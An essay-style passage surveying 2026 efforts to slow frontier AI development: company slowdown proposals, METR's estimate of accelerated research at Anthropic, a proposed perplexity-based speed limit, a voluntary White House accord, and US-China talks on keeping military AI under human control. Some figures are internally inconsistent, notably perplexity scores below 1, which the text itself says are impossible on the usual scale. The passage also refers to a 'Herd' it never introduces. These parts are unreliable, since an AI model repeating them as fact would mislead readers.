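In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that did not commit their employers to anything. In August, several companies seemed to have slowed down. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test frontier models, and other AI leaders had endorsed the idea, but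 their endorsements did not oblige any company to submit its models.

In September, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that companies admit independent evaluators with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its limits on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. OpenAI later announced that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, according to *AI #197* (thezvi). So one of Amodei's three proposals had spread to a rival within a few months, but it was the only one that a company could carry out alone.

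Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that when Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for a slower race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could help preserve Anthropic's lead, and competitors have an obvious reason to suspect that this is its purpose. Amodei's fears may be genuine, but rivals would be more likely to accept a pace set by someone who didn't compete with them.

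The need for some agreement became more pressing in November. METR estimated that the pace of AI research at Anthropic had doubled by October, probably because of automation, though the increase could be anywhere from 30% to a tripling (Kahn). Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling as recently as September, and METR saw no reason why the pace should not increase further. Days before Kahn's article appeared, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

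Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded with a way to measure a slowdown. Leading laboratories would agree not to go below a set perplexity score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) reports scores of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. Ordinary perplexity can't be less than 1, so these figures must use some related scale.

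A shared measure would help rivals see whether others were keeping to a limit. But reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score on this measure, so a company could respect the limit and still make dangerous progress. Pachocki didn't name a first threshold, and no company has signed a binding deal. Rivals would probably also need outside auditors before they trusted one another's figures.

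At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for laws that would impose compulsory risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and speed limits on recursive self-improvement and on frontier development in general. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. The government could also block models it judged unsafe. These rules would bind every American developer, but only if Congress passed them.

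Anthropic has meanwhile slowed its own capabilities work without a joint agreement. It delayed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. The delay is significant because the median leader stays at the top of Epoch's index for only seven weeks. But Anthropic waits just 14 days before using a new model for further capabilities research, less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei suggests for everyone. It can also end these measures at any time, as it did with its earlier pledge to pause.

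*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Some critics thought they did too little. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (thezvi) argues that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence by racing itself, and that its good example on safety doesn't make up for this, because even its own standards are far too low. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Much the same fear drives the players in Herd's dilemma.

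### What governments agreed

In late September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. It could make dangerous systems easier to notice, but it doesn't require anyone to stop building them.

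Trump has rejected anything stronger. In November he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which he called "almost completely good", though he added that people had to watch it carefully (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He was refusing the kind of treaty that MIRI wants, and his government is one of the two that would have to lead it.

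His administration has nevertheless begun to talk to China. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). They then agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (Business Standard, 2026, *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry*). Such a channel could keep one government from blaming the other for an attack by a rogue AI, but it wouldn't prevent either from building a more dangerous system.

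Bessent said that when Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. China's state news agency reported that Xi had urged the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The agreement doesn't rule out a pivotal act even if both sides keep it, because an attack that an AGI carries out on a president's orders still involves a human.

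Bessent also said that the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Export limits slow China's developers without China's agreement. They may protect the American lead, but they give China a reason to doubt that an offer of joint restraint is sincere.

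Some members of Congress want to go much further. Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently (Common Dreams). If it became law, it would be binding, but only in the United States. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

So far, this record supports Herd's reply more than his critic's prediction. Presidents, legislators and the heads of leading laboratories all talk about superintelligence in public, but none of their agreements legally obliges a developer to slow down. However, the critic was predicting how people would react to a much more disruptive AI than they had seen by 2026, and a change of government or a serious accident could still make a binding agreement possible. The pace of research limits how long the world can wait for one. If the pace doubled everywhere, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic,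 a treaty that took three years to negotiate would come into force after six years' worth of progress at the old rate.
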